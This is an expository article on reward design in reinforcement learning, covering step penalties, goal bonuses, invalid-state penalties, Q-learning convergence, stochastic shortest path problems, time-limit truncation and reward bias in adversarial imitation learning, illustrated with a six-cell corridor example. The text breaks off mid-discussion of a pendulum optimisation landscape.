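# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how step penalties, goal bonuses and invalid-state penalties affect what is learned

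## Rewards, returns and three meanings of convergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards, without being shown the right action. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The choice of rewards therefore determines what the program learns, and it is easy to choose them badly. For tasks with a goal, designers tend to combine a small penalty for every step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for illegal moves or forbidden states.

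The Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a standard practice task for learning programs, has a step penalty, a goal bonus and a penalty for illegal actions. A taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four marked squares. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step, +20 for a correct delivery and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger. The designer decides what counts as illegal. Driving into a wall also achieves nothing, but the reward for it is only the ordinary −1.

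### States, actions and returns

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. The taxi task has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the four marked squares or the taxi itself) and four destinations. An *action* is a choice open to the learner, here one of four moves, a pick-up or a drop-off. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next. It may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *reward* is the number that comes with a transition. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

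The learner tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a run. This sum is often discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. Rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on then give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much. If γ is below 1 and no reward is larger than R in size, the return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), even on a run that never stops. Without discounting, this limit does not apply, and the total stays finite only if the task itself ensures it.

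An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. *Termination* is an end that belongs to the task, after which no further reward or penalty counts. A taxi episode terminates when the passenger gets out at the right place. The usual time limit also cuts off an unfinished episode after 200 steps, but this is not termination, so an estimate of the return should still include the rewards that would have followed.

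### A corridor of six cells

A corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 is big enough to show every one of these reward terms at work. The learner starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at a time. The goal is cell 5, where the episode terminates. A move left from cell 0 leaves the learner where it was. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, used this layout with costs that rise from cell to cell. A version with the usual reward terms needs a per-step penalty c, a goal bonus G and an invalid-state penalty p, none of them negative:

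- a move from cell 4 into the goal pays G − c and ends the episode;
- a move left from cell 0, which is illegal, pays −c − p;
- every other move pays −c.

The best run from cell 0 is five moves to the right, with an undiscounted return of G − 5c. Each legal step back lowers the return by 2c, because the learner needs another step to regain the lost cell, and each bump into the wall lowers it by c + p. With c = 1, G = 10 and p = 5, the straight run returns 10 − 5 = 5. A run that first bumps into the wall once returns 5 − 6 = −1.

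### Q-learning and its guarantee

Q-learning is one of the oldest methods for learning from such rewards, and a good deal of convergence theory concerns it. The learner keeps a table with one entry, the *Q-value* Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each move the learner replaces one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

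Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for s′ over all actions a′, or zero if the episode has terminated. The square bracket is a new estimate that combines the observed reward with the table's current estimate of later rewards. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this new estimate.

Take the corridor with the numbers above, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every entry at zero. The first arrival at the goal moves the entry for going right in cell 4 from 0 to 4.5, halfway to the reward of 9. Cell 3 gets nothing from this until the learner next goes right from there, when the bracket comes to −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05. Value spreads back from the goal in this way, a cell at a time, and with enough visits the table settles at these numbers:

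| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2.47 | 3.85 | 5.39 | 7.10 | 9.00 |
| Move left | −3.78 | 1.22 | 2.47 | 3.85 | 5.39 |

Moving right has the larger entry in every cell, so the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the largest Q-value, leads straight to the goal. During training, learners usually follow an *ε-greedy* policy instead, taking a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

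Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table settles at the right numbers under fairly mild-looking conditions. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a γ below 1. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. And for each state-action pair, the learning rates used on successive visits must satisfy

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞.

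Every Q-value then converges to its optimal value with probability 1. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions, but a constant rate does not, because the sum of its squares is infinite.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains what each condition is for. Exploration makes it possible to identify the values, and the learning rates balance tracking new information against suppressing noise. The table stops changing before it is correct if the rates shrink too fast, while noisy samples keep changing it if the rates do not shrink. A deterministic problem has no noise to suppress, and Georgiev and colleagues showed that a constant rate of 1 then gets the whole table right after finitely many updates, as long as the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair.

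Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an artificial decision problem built from the learner's experiences. Each card in a stack records one experience's state, action, reward, next state and learning rate, with the cards kept in order. Cards are drawn from the top, and each matching one is replayed with a probability given by its learning rate. The current Q-values are the optimal values of this artificial problem. As the stack grows, the problem's transitions and average rewards approach those of the real task, so its optimal values, and therefore the Q-values, do too. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

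The condition that causes trouble in practice is that every state-action pair must be visited infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this is strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that it already follows from the requirement that each pair's learning rates sum to infinity, since they cannot do so over a finite number of visits. Random exploration does not always satisfy the condition. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes a learner that restarts only on reaching a terminal state. If it enters a group of non-terminal states with no way out, the episode never ends, and everything outside that group gets only finitely many visits.

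The guarantee also applies only when the values are stored in a look-up table. Q-learning may not converge correctly when they are stored another way, such as in a neural network. Watkins and Dayan sketched an extension to undiscounted problems, but only those in which the learner is certain to end up in a goal state. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and gives no bound on how long the values take to get close.

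Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of deriving the policy from a table of values. They sample runs and shift the parameters to raise the expected return, so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely.

### What "does it converge?" can mean

Someone who complains that a learner "did not converge" may have any of these questions in mind:

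- Do the value estimates settle at finite numbers?
- Does the learned policy become the best one for the reward as written, within the training available?
- Does that policy do what the designer wanted?

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case of unlimited training, the greedy policy becomes optimal in the limit because the Q-values converge. The mathematics does not represent what the designer wanted. With finite training, or with one of the conditions missing, any of the three kinds of convergence can occur without the others, as the corridor example shows.

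Values can keep changing forever even when the greedy policy is already optimal. Suppose the goal bonus is 9 or 11 with equal probability, and the learning rate stays at 0.5. Once the effect of the starting values has faded, the entry for going right from cell 4 keeps moving between 8 and 10. But the entry for going left from there stays at or below 6.2, and there is a similar gap in every other cell. So the greedy policy remains the best one for the reward as written, and it does what the designer wanted.

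Georgiev and colleagues found much the same on larger grids. They use "converge" in a stricter sense, which requires the learned values to match, at every state, the optimal values that a planner computes from a full description of the task. On one deterministic grid, learners that acted at random half the time or less never met this standard in 100 runs per setting. They still learned the correct value of the starting state, and did so sooner than learners that explored more. This took 0.17 seconds on average with no random moves and 1.28 seconds when every move was random. Under the stricter definition, a wrong value at a state that the best path never visits counts as a failure to converge, even though it doesn't affect the route from start to goal.

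Georgiev and colleagues then made the moves slightly unreliable, so that a command had its intended effect 99% of the time. With fully random exploration and a constant learning rate of 0.99, no run on another of the grids reached the optimal value even for the starting state. The resulting paths were still 28 to 32 steps long, compared with 28 to 31 for the planner. More episodes did not bring the values closer to the optimum, which they take as a sign that the values had converged to the wrong numbers. They may be right, but estimates that keep fluctuating would also stay at a constant average distance from the optimum, and a learning rate near 1 tends to cause such fluctuation.

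Values can also settle while the policy is still bad. This happens in the corridor if c is 0, G is still 10, p is still 5, every entry starts at zero, and the learner always acts greedily, going left when entries tie. The learner bumps into the wall once, which lowers the entry for going left in cell 0. It then steps right to cell 1, where the entries tie, so it steps back to cell 0 and repeats these two moves forever. Every update after the bump replaces a zero with a zero, so the table stays finite and stable, but the learner never reaches the goal.

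A correct value for the starting state does not guarantee a good policy either. On a grid where commands succeeded 99.9% of the time, Georgiev and colleagues ran a purely greedy learner that found the optimal starting value in every run. Yet its paths to the goal ranged from 64 to 27,731 steps, probably because rare slips pushed the robot off its usual route into states that it had hardly visited and whose values were still inaccurate.

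More exploration or a better learning rate can fix those failures, but neither helps when the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the designer of the corridor replaces the per-step penalty with a reward of 2 for every move, to encourage the robot to keep moving, and leaves G = 10, p = 5 and γ = 0.9 unchanged. Stepping from cell 4 into the goal now gives a return of 12 and ends the episode, while walking back and forth forever gives 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The conditions of the convergence theorem can all still hold. The Q-values then converge to 20 for every legal move that does not end the episode, and the greedy policy is the best one for the reward as written, but it never enters the goal. A reward is *misspecified* when its best policy is not the behaviour the designer wanted. Extra rewards meant as encouragement can easily cause this, although one form of them, potential-based shaping, leaves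 the best policies unchanged under certain conditions.

Too little training or exploration can hide the mistake. Suppose the reward is still 2 per move, the table starts at zero, and the first episode happens to go straight to the goal. Every entry for moving right is then positive, while every entry for moving left is still zero. If training stops there, the greedy policy reaches the goal in five moves and the designer is satisfied, even though the policy is far from optimal for the reward as written. If training continues with enough exploration to discover the value of moving left, the robot learns to collect more reward but stops reaching the goal.

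## When the total reward is finite

The Q-values in the corridor settled at finite numbers because γ was 0.9. But discounting does not suit a task such as delivering a taxi passenger quickly, where a minute at the end of the journey matters as much as a minute at the start. Without discounting (γ = 1), however, the total reward may not be finite, and Q-learning may then have no correct values to converge to. In some tasks, there is more than one set of values it could converge to.

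### Stochastic shortest path problems

In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, the aim is to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost. Moves may be random, and costs are not discounted. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the corridor is an example when γ = 1. An ordinary move costs c, and the move into the goal costs c − G, which is negative if the bonus G exceeds the penalty c.

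Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace these problems to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh assumed that every step has a positive cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allowed positive and negative costs in the same task, which is necessary when a reward includes both step penalties and a goal bonus.

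Their theory depends on the idea of a *proper* policy, one that reaches termination with probability 1 from every state. Always moving right in the corridor is proper, but pacing between cells 2 and 3 is not. They impose two conditions:

- at least one policy is proper;
- every improper policy has an infinite total cost (a return of −∞) from at least one state.

If both hold, and there are finitely many states and actions, every state has a finite value V(s), the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. These values are also the only solution of the *Bellman equation*:

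V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and V is zero after termination. A planner can start from any guess for V and approach the correct values by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Yu and Heidt (2026) restate the theorem in terms of rewards in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. In their version, any policy that takes a maximising action in every state is both optimal and proper, so a greedy learner with the correct values is certain to finish.

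A per-step penalty usually keeps improper policies from being optimal. If every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, as *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually assumes, a run that never ends has an infinite cost. A goal bonus does no harm because the learner collects it only once, but a bonus that it can collect repeatedly may outweigh the penalty. For tasks in which moves always have the intended effect, the test in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) is whether every loop has a positive expected cost.

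### Values with no finite limit

Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.1, and entering cell B earns a bonus of 1 every time. Moving from the neighbouring cell A into B then gives a reward of 0.9 and moving back gives −0.1, so each round trip adds 0.8. For a learner that keeps repeating the trip, the Bellman equation requires V(A) = 0.9 + V(B) and V(B) = −0.1 + V(A). Together these give V(A) = V(A) + 0.8, which no finite number satisfies. Putting a goal next to A does not remove the incentive to loop, however large the goal's bonus, because one more round trip before finishing always adds another 0.8. A step penalty above 0.5 removes the incentive, since each round trip then reduces the total reward.

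This kind of divergence is easy to miss. With a learning rate of 1, both Q-values rise by 0.8 per round trip. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets the convergence theorem's condition on learning rates. With that rate and a table that starts at zero, the entry for stepping from A to B is only about 6.7 after a million round trips, and the next trip raises it by less than a millionth. On a graph this looks like convergence, but the entry keeps growing without limit, roughly as 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of trips.

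Value estimates can also fall without limit. Suppose the corridor contains a pit, a forbidden cell with no exit and a reward of −1 per step. Its value would have to satisfy V = −1 + V, which no finite number does, and with a learning rate of 1 each update lowers the estimate by another 1. No policy is proper, because none reaches termination from the pit. If moves always succeed, the learner can still avoid the pit, and the other cells keep finite values.

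With random slips, the reward can no longer separate a nearly perfect policy from the worst one. If each move has a 1% chance of ending in the pit, a policy that heads straight for the goal reaches it about 95% of the time, but its expected return is −∞, the same as for jumping into the pit at once. The requirement that a proper policy exists rules this out. A designer can meet it by ending the episode with a one-off penalty when the agent falls into the pit, although the learner may then fail early to avoid a long run of step penalties.

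### Loops that cost nothing

A loop whose rewards sum to zero causes a different problem: the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with a small example, restated here in terms of rewards. A learner in cell X can finish for a reward of 1 or step to cell Y for a reward of 0. From Y it can only step back to X, also for a reward of 0. The Bellman equations are V(X) = max(1, V(Y)) and V(Y) = V(X). The true value of both cells is 1, but setting both to 7, or to any other number above 1, also satisfies the equations.

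A Q-learner whose entries for the two free moves start at 7 will therefore keep them at 7. It may try finishing and learn that this is worth 1, but it will still prefer the loop. More exploration does not help, because every update of a free move leaves its value at 7.

A greedy policy can fail even when its values are correct. Finishing and stepping to Y both have a Q-value of 1, since the learner can always come back and finish later. A greedy policy that always breaks this tie by stepping to Y never finishes and collects no reward. The corridor has the same problem if c = 0, G = 10 and γ = 1, because every legal move then has a Q-value of 10.

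A step penalty of 0.1 fixes both problems. The only solution is then 0.9 for X and 0.8 for Y, and stepping from X to Y has a Q-value of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for finishing. If the Q-values for the loop start at 7, they fall by 0.2 per round trip at a learning rate of 1, so the learner switches to finishing after about thirty trips.

Free loops cause fewer problems when there are no bonuses. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that if no reward is positive and some optimal policy is proper, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution in which no value is positive. A planner whose initial values are all zero or below will find it. The X and Y example shows that the corresponding claim fails when no reward is negative, as when the only reward is a goal bonus.

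The condition about an optimal proper policy also matters. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes a task with a single state in which finishing carries a penalty and waiting does not. The decision-maker can make the penalty as small as it likes but not zero, so the only optimal policy is to wait forever.

### Q-learning without discounting

Watkins and Dayan extended their convergence proof to undiscounted tasks, but only those in which every policy eventually finishes. Tsitsiklis gave a new proof for that case and also covered tasks with improper policies. Q-learning converges with probability 1 under the two conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis if its entries stay bounded. The usual requirements on exploration and learning rates still apply, and the entries for the terminal state must start at zero.

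Tsitsiklis proved that the entries stay bounded if no reward is positive and the table starts at or below zero. That proof doesn't cover the very common design in which the goal bonus is larger than the step penalty. Yu and Bertsekas (2013) proved in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the entries stay bounded with probability 1 in this case too. Q-learning therefore converges in the undiscounted corridor for any step penalty above zero, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates.

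With discounting, one pass of the Bellman equation over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A similar bound holds without discounting if every policy is proper. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2025) proves convergence using a factor of 1 − 1/T, where T is the longest expected time to termination from any state under any policy. Here, each state's error is measured relative to that state's own longest expected time. A T of 100 steps therefore affects convergence speed much as γ = 0.99 does.

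With improper policies, there may be no such factor. In another of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent can finish for a reward of −2 or wait for a reward of −1 per step. The correct value is −2. A planner that starts with a guess of 1,000 lowers it by 1 per update, so it needs 1,002 updates to reach the correct value. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that the classical conditions guarantee convergence in the limit but may be too weak to bound its speed. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have made little progress on such bounds for undiscounted episodes of varying length.

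*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, a later paper, studies a reward with no step penalty. The reward is 1 for reaching a target and 0 for any other ending, and γ is 1, so the value of a state is the highest achievable probability of reaching the target. The paper proves that Q-learning converges if the learner cannot stay among non-terminal states forever. It treats the problem as separate from stochastic shortest paths because there may be no policy that is certain to reach the target. But if failed endings also count as termination, every policy is proper, and Tsitsiklis's theorem seems to cover the case already.

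The paper's experiments show how slowly Q-learning can learn. On a benchmark with a goal 76 steps away, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n still had the starting state's value wrong by 1.0, the largest possible error, after 280 million samples, even though every episode had reached the goal. When the program saved its updates until the end of each episode and applied them in reverse order, it got the value right within 215 samples.

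The theory is less complete for methods that adjust a policy directly. Guin and Bhatnagar prove convergence for several methods that learn values and a policy together, but they assume that every policy is proper, meaning that it reaches a terminal state with probability 1. They say that an extension to the weaker conditions is possible. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) assumes that returns are finite, which excludes both loops that earn reward forever and pits where penalties accumulate forever.

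### What discounting repairs

Discounting gives all three examples finite and unique values. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return of the same task with an added 1% chance of ending after each step. Every run of that task eventually ends, so every policy is proper. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) treats discounted tasks as a special case of the shortest path problem.

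For the pit, the equation becomes V = −1 + 0.99V, so the value is −100. With a learning rate of 1, an estimate that starts at zero reaches −63 after 100 updates and comes within 1 of −100 after 459. The paying loop is worth about 40.3 from cell A. In the example with the free loop, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.99, and no other values solve the equations.

But these numbers depend heavily on γ. The pit is worth −10 with γ = 0.9 and −1,000 with γ = 0.999, although the penalty per step is the same. Discounting also does not correct a bad reward. With a goal worth 10 next to A, the best policy is still to go round the loop forever. In other tasks, discounting itself can make the goal not worth reaching.

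Georgiev and colleagues prefer to leave out discounting and end the task at the goal, with no cost afterwards. The best total cost is then finite whenever the goal is reachable. This works in their planning problems, which have no negative costs, but it would not stop a learner from exploiting the rewarding loop.

### Time limits and real endings

A cap on episode length also keeps totals finite. With a limit of 200 steps, the total penalty from the pit is at most 200, and the rewarding loop yields 80 over a full episode. Georgiev and colleagues used a cap of 3,000 steps for another purpose, to let greedy learners escape from loops. But a cap makes the value of a state depend on the time left. Without discounting, falling into the pit brings a total penalty of 190 with 190 steps left, but only 10 with 10 steps left. If the limit is part of the task, a state that doesn't include the time left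 is missing relevant information.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for learning tasks, uses the word *truncation* for a cut-off that is not a termination. For example, a driver in a race that ends after a set number of laps should optimise for exactly that number, but if the experimenter stops the simulation at that point while the race itself has no such limit, that is a truncation, and the driver should act as though the race will go on.

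The Q-learning update should drop the future term, γ · max Q(s′, a′), when an episode terminates but keep it when the episode is truncated. A program that treats truncation as termination counts all later rewards as zero, which makes bad states look better than they are and good states look worse.

With γ = 0.99, the correct value of being in the pit is −100. If the program treats the cut-off as a real ending, the estimate depends on when the learner tends to fall in, which changes during training. When the learner always falls in at the start of a 200-step episode, one update in 200 leaves out future reward, and the estimate settles around the solution of V = −1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, which is about −67. When it always falls in with ten steps left, one update in ten leaves out future reward, and the estimate is about −9.

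In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied this error on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and episodes stop after three steps. They trained Q-learning with random actions, random starting cells and γ = 0.99. It learned the right value, 49, for cells next to the larger goal, but in cells further away a third of the updates left out future rewards.

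Their formula gives an estimated value of about 12 for a cell that is four moves from the larger goal and too far from the smaller one for it to affect the estimate. This is wrong whichever task the designer had in mind. If the time limit is part of the task, the learner cannot reach the goal in time and should stay put, for a value of 0. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the value should be about 44.6. The learned policy always headed for the nearest goal, even when there was too little time to reach it.

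The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only a way to cut training episodes short. When it was part of the task, Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the state, and the learner went for the nearest goal only when it had enough time to reach it. When the limit was only for training, they kept the estimated value of future rewards in the update at the cut-off, and the learner went for the most rewarding goal.

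Another example from the same paper shows why a learner may need to know the time when the time limit is part of the task. Staying in the first state gives no reward, while jumping gives a reward of 1 but leads to a trap with a penalty of 1 per step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step. A learner that doesn't know the time can do no better than never jump.

In their tests on simulated robots, a one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps when the future term was kept at the cut-off. When the limit was real and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but made it fall. Without that information, and with γ = 1, training often diverged drastically. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from keeping the future term,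 particularly on two simulated walking tasks in which episodes often run to the time limit.

False endings do further damage when a program stores old experience and learns from it again. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the program treated cut-offs as real endings, performance fell quickly as the size of the store increased. When it kept the future term at cut-offs, it learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. They attribute the drop to stored endings going out of date, because the pattern of cut-offs changes as the program's behaviour changes.

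## Per-step penalties and the incentive to end an episode

A step penalty discourages loops that would otherwise go unpenalised and favours short routes. According to *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), it can also greatly speed up exploration. However, it makes every way of ending the episode more attractive, including those the designer wanted the learner to avoid.

### Why a constant can change the best policy

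Suppose a task never ends and the designer subtracts c from every reward. The return then falls by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, values fall by 10 from every starting state and for every policy. A policy that was better than another by 3 is still better by 3, so the best policy stays the same. A constant bonus raises every value equally, so it doesn't change the best policy either.

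If the episode ends after T steps, the learner pays the penalty only T times. The return falls by

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or by cT without discounting. With the same numbers, an episode of one step loses 1, one of five steps loses 4.1 and one of twenty steps loses 8.8. This makes no difference if every episode has the same length whatever the learner does. But if the learner's choices affect the length, the penalty favours policies that finish sooner, and a different policy may become the best one.

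Termination can also be described as entering an *absorbing state*, which the learner can never leave and where every reward is zero. A step penalty applies everywhere except in that state. If the designer subtracted c there too, every value would again fall by c/(1 − γ) and the best policy would not change. The incentive to end an episode therefore comes from the zero rewards that follow it, which are better than a penalty at every step.

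### A corridor with a pit

Put a pit one step to the left of cell 0 in the corridor, where the wall used to be. The pit in the previous section had no exit, but this one ends the episode at once, with an invalid-state penalty p. Without discounting, the learner in cell 0 has two sensible options:

- walk five steps to the goal, for a return of G − 5c;
- step into the pit, for a return of −p − c.

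With G = 10 and p = 10, the return is 10 − 5c for reaching the goal and −10 − c for jumping into the pit. The two are equal at c = 5, and above that the best policy is to jump. At c = 6, for example, reaching the goal returns −20 and jumping returns −16. If the pit carries no penalty, the threshold drops to 2.5. In general, jumping is better when c exceeds (G + p)/4, the difference in reward between the two endings divided by the four extra steps needed to reach the goal. Discounting shifts the thresholds, to about 5.35 and 2.12 with γ = 0.9.

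The threshold also depends on where the learner starts. From cell 1, the goal is four steps away and the pit is two. With c = 6, reaching the goal returns −14 and entering the pit returns −22, so a designer who tests the policy only from cell 1 will see it reach the goal every time.

A step penalty that is safe in a small task may be too large for a bigger version. In the five-step corridor, c = 1 is well below the threshold. But if the designer lengthens the corridor without changing the rewards, entering the pit becomes the best choice once the goal is more than 21 steps away.

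### The same effect with unreliable moves

A well-known example comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns, three rows and one blocked square. The exit in the top right corner is worth +1, and the exit directly below it is worth −1. The robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to the left or right of it, at right angles. It stays put if it hits a wall. Every square apart from the exits has the same step reward, and there is no discounting.

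The chapter gives these best policies for different step rewards:

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | From the bottom row, go the long way round, away from the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all: beside the −1 exit, push against a wall until a slip leads to safety |
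| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |

The chapter draws the policies for some ranges of step reward and mentions six more that other values produce. In the corridor, the penalty only determined which ending to choose, but here it also determines how much risk the robot should take to save time. A designer who changes the penalty to speed the robot up may therefore also make it less careful.

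The thresholds arise for the same reason as in the corridor. For any policy that is certain to finish, the expected return is the expected number of steps times the step reward r, plus the expected value of the exit, so it is linear in r. From the square directly to the left of the −1 exit, a robot that heads right takes 1.38 steps on average and ends at −1 about 91% of the time, for an expected return of −0.82 + 1.38r. A robot that heads up takes 2.33 steps on average and reaches +1 about 88% of the time, for an expected return of 0.75 + 2.33r. The two returns are equal at about r = −1.65, and below that it is better to head for the −1 exit.

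This is slightly lower than the chapter's −1.6284. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) gives an arrow for each square, and the robot in this square still heads for +1 whenever the step reward is below −1.6284. By the calculation above, that is right only down to about −1.65.

Designers also differ over whether to apply the step penalty to the last move. The textbook chapter attaches rewards to squares, so the robot still receives the penalty for the square it leaves when it moves into an exit. Hahsler, in *MDP*, attaches rewards to moves and applies no step penalty to a move into an exit. With a step reward of −0.04, this raises the value of the starting square from 0.705 to 0.745, but the best policy is the same because every run that finishes avoids exactly one step penalty.

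### Rewards that a program learns

Designers who write a reward by hand can see whether it is positive or negative. But in *imitation learning*, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, some methods construct the reward themselves. One is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the learner. The reward increases with D, so the learner gets more of it by acting like the expert.

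Two common formulas for this reward, where D is the discriminator's output, are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. A discriminator that has learned nothing gives D = 0.5 for every move, so the first formula gives a constant bonus of about 0.69 per step and the second a constant penalty of the same size. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use the term *survival bias* for the pull towards prolonging an episode when rewards are positive, and *termination bias* for the pull towards ending it early when they are negative.

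They also trained learners with D fixed at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. With the negative formula, the learners still solved the simpler tasks, where the episode could end only at the goal. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned to imitate the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how the positive formula can reward a learner for delaying the goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. Stepping back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it, but the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

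The calculated rewards are about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the move into the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06. The direct route would return more only if the first move's reward were less than about 2% of the last move's, and here it is 63%.

This calculation treats the discriminator as fixed, although it changes with the learner during training. If the learner stopped going to the goal, that move would appear only in the expert's data, and the discriminator would give it a much larger reward. So the example does not prove that a learner will loop forever. But a learner that copied the expert perfectly would not keep doing so either, because D would be 0.5 for both of the expert's moves and the detour would still yield more reward.

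Jena and colleagues work out when looping pays if the discriminator is perfect, giving a reward of R for each of the expert's moves and nothing for any other. One move from the goal, finishing is worth R. Alternating between a wrong move and a right one is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds when γ is about 0.618 or higher. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

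Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned Kostrikov and colleagues' example into two tests for *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. The learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test, so the expert keeps the episode going, and −1 in the other, so the expert ends it.

Three implementations of GAIL were run on both tests, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert when each step was worth +1 but did worse than random behaviour when each step was worth −1. The third did the opposite. A researcher who had used only one of the tests could have concluded that GAIL works well or that it fails, depending on the implementation.

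A program can also learn a reward from people's preferences by asking them which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total reward. If the clips are equally long, these choices don't depend on any constant added to the reward at every step. For example, adding 5 to each of three steps adds 15 to both totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the constant in the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and so is the resulting incentive to end or prolong an episode.

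They tested this in 90 small grid tasks, using artificial preferences based on how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. A policy can either maximise the total of the learned scores or take the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to every score cannot affect the second method. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs.

Knox and colleagues had predicted which would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the truly best policy ends the episode. They were right in 73 of the 75 cases. With a positive loop, maximising the total makes the learner never end the episode, which helps only if the task calls for that. But most runs showed no difference, so an arbitrary constant does not always do harm.

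### Traps on the way to a good policy

An agent can learn to end episodes early even when that is not the best policy. In the corridor with step penalty c = 1, goal bonus G = 10 and pit penalty p = 10, walking straight to the goal returns 5 and jumping into the pit returns −11. But an untrained agent that wanders for 40 steps before reaching the goal gets −30, so jumping into the pit improves its return. If it then stops exploring, it will never discover the direct route.

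Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, plotted this kind of trap for a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The controller has a single parameter θ, and the motor's torque is θ times the angle from vertical. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. For each value of θ, they averaged the total penalty over ten starting angles, so the plot shows the whole function an optimiser would have to minimise.

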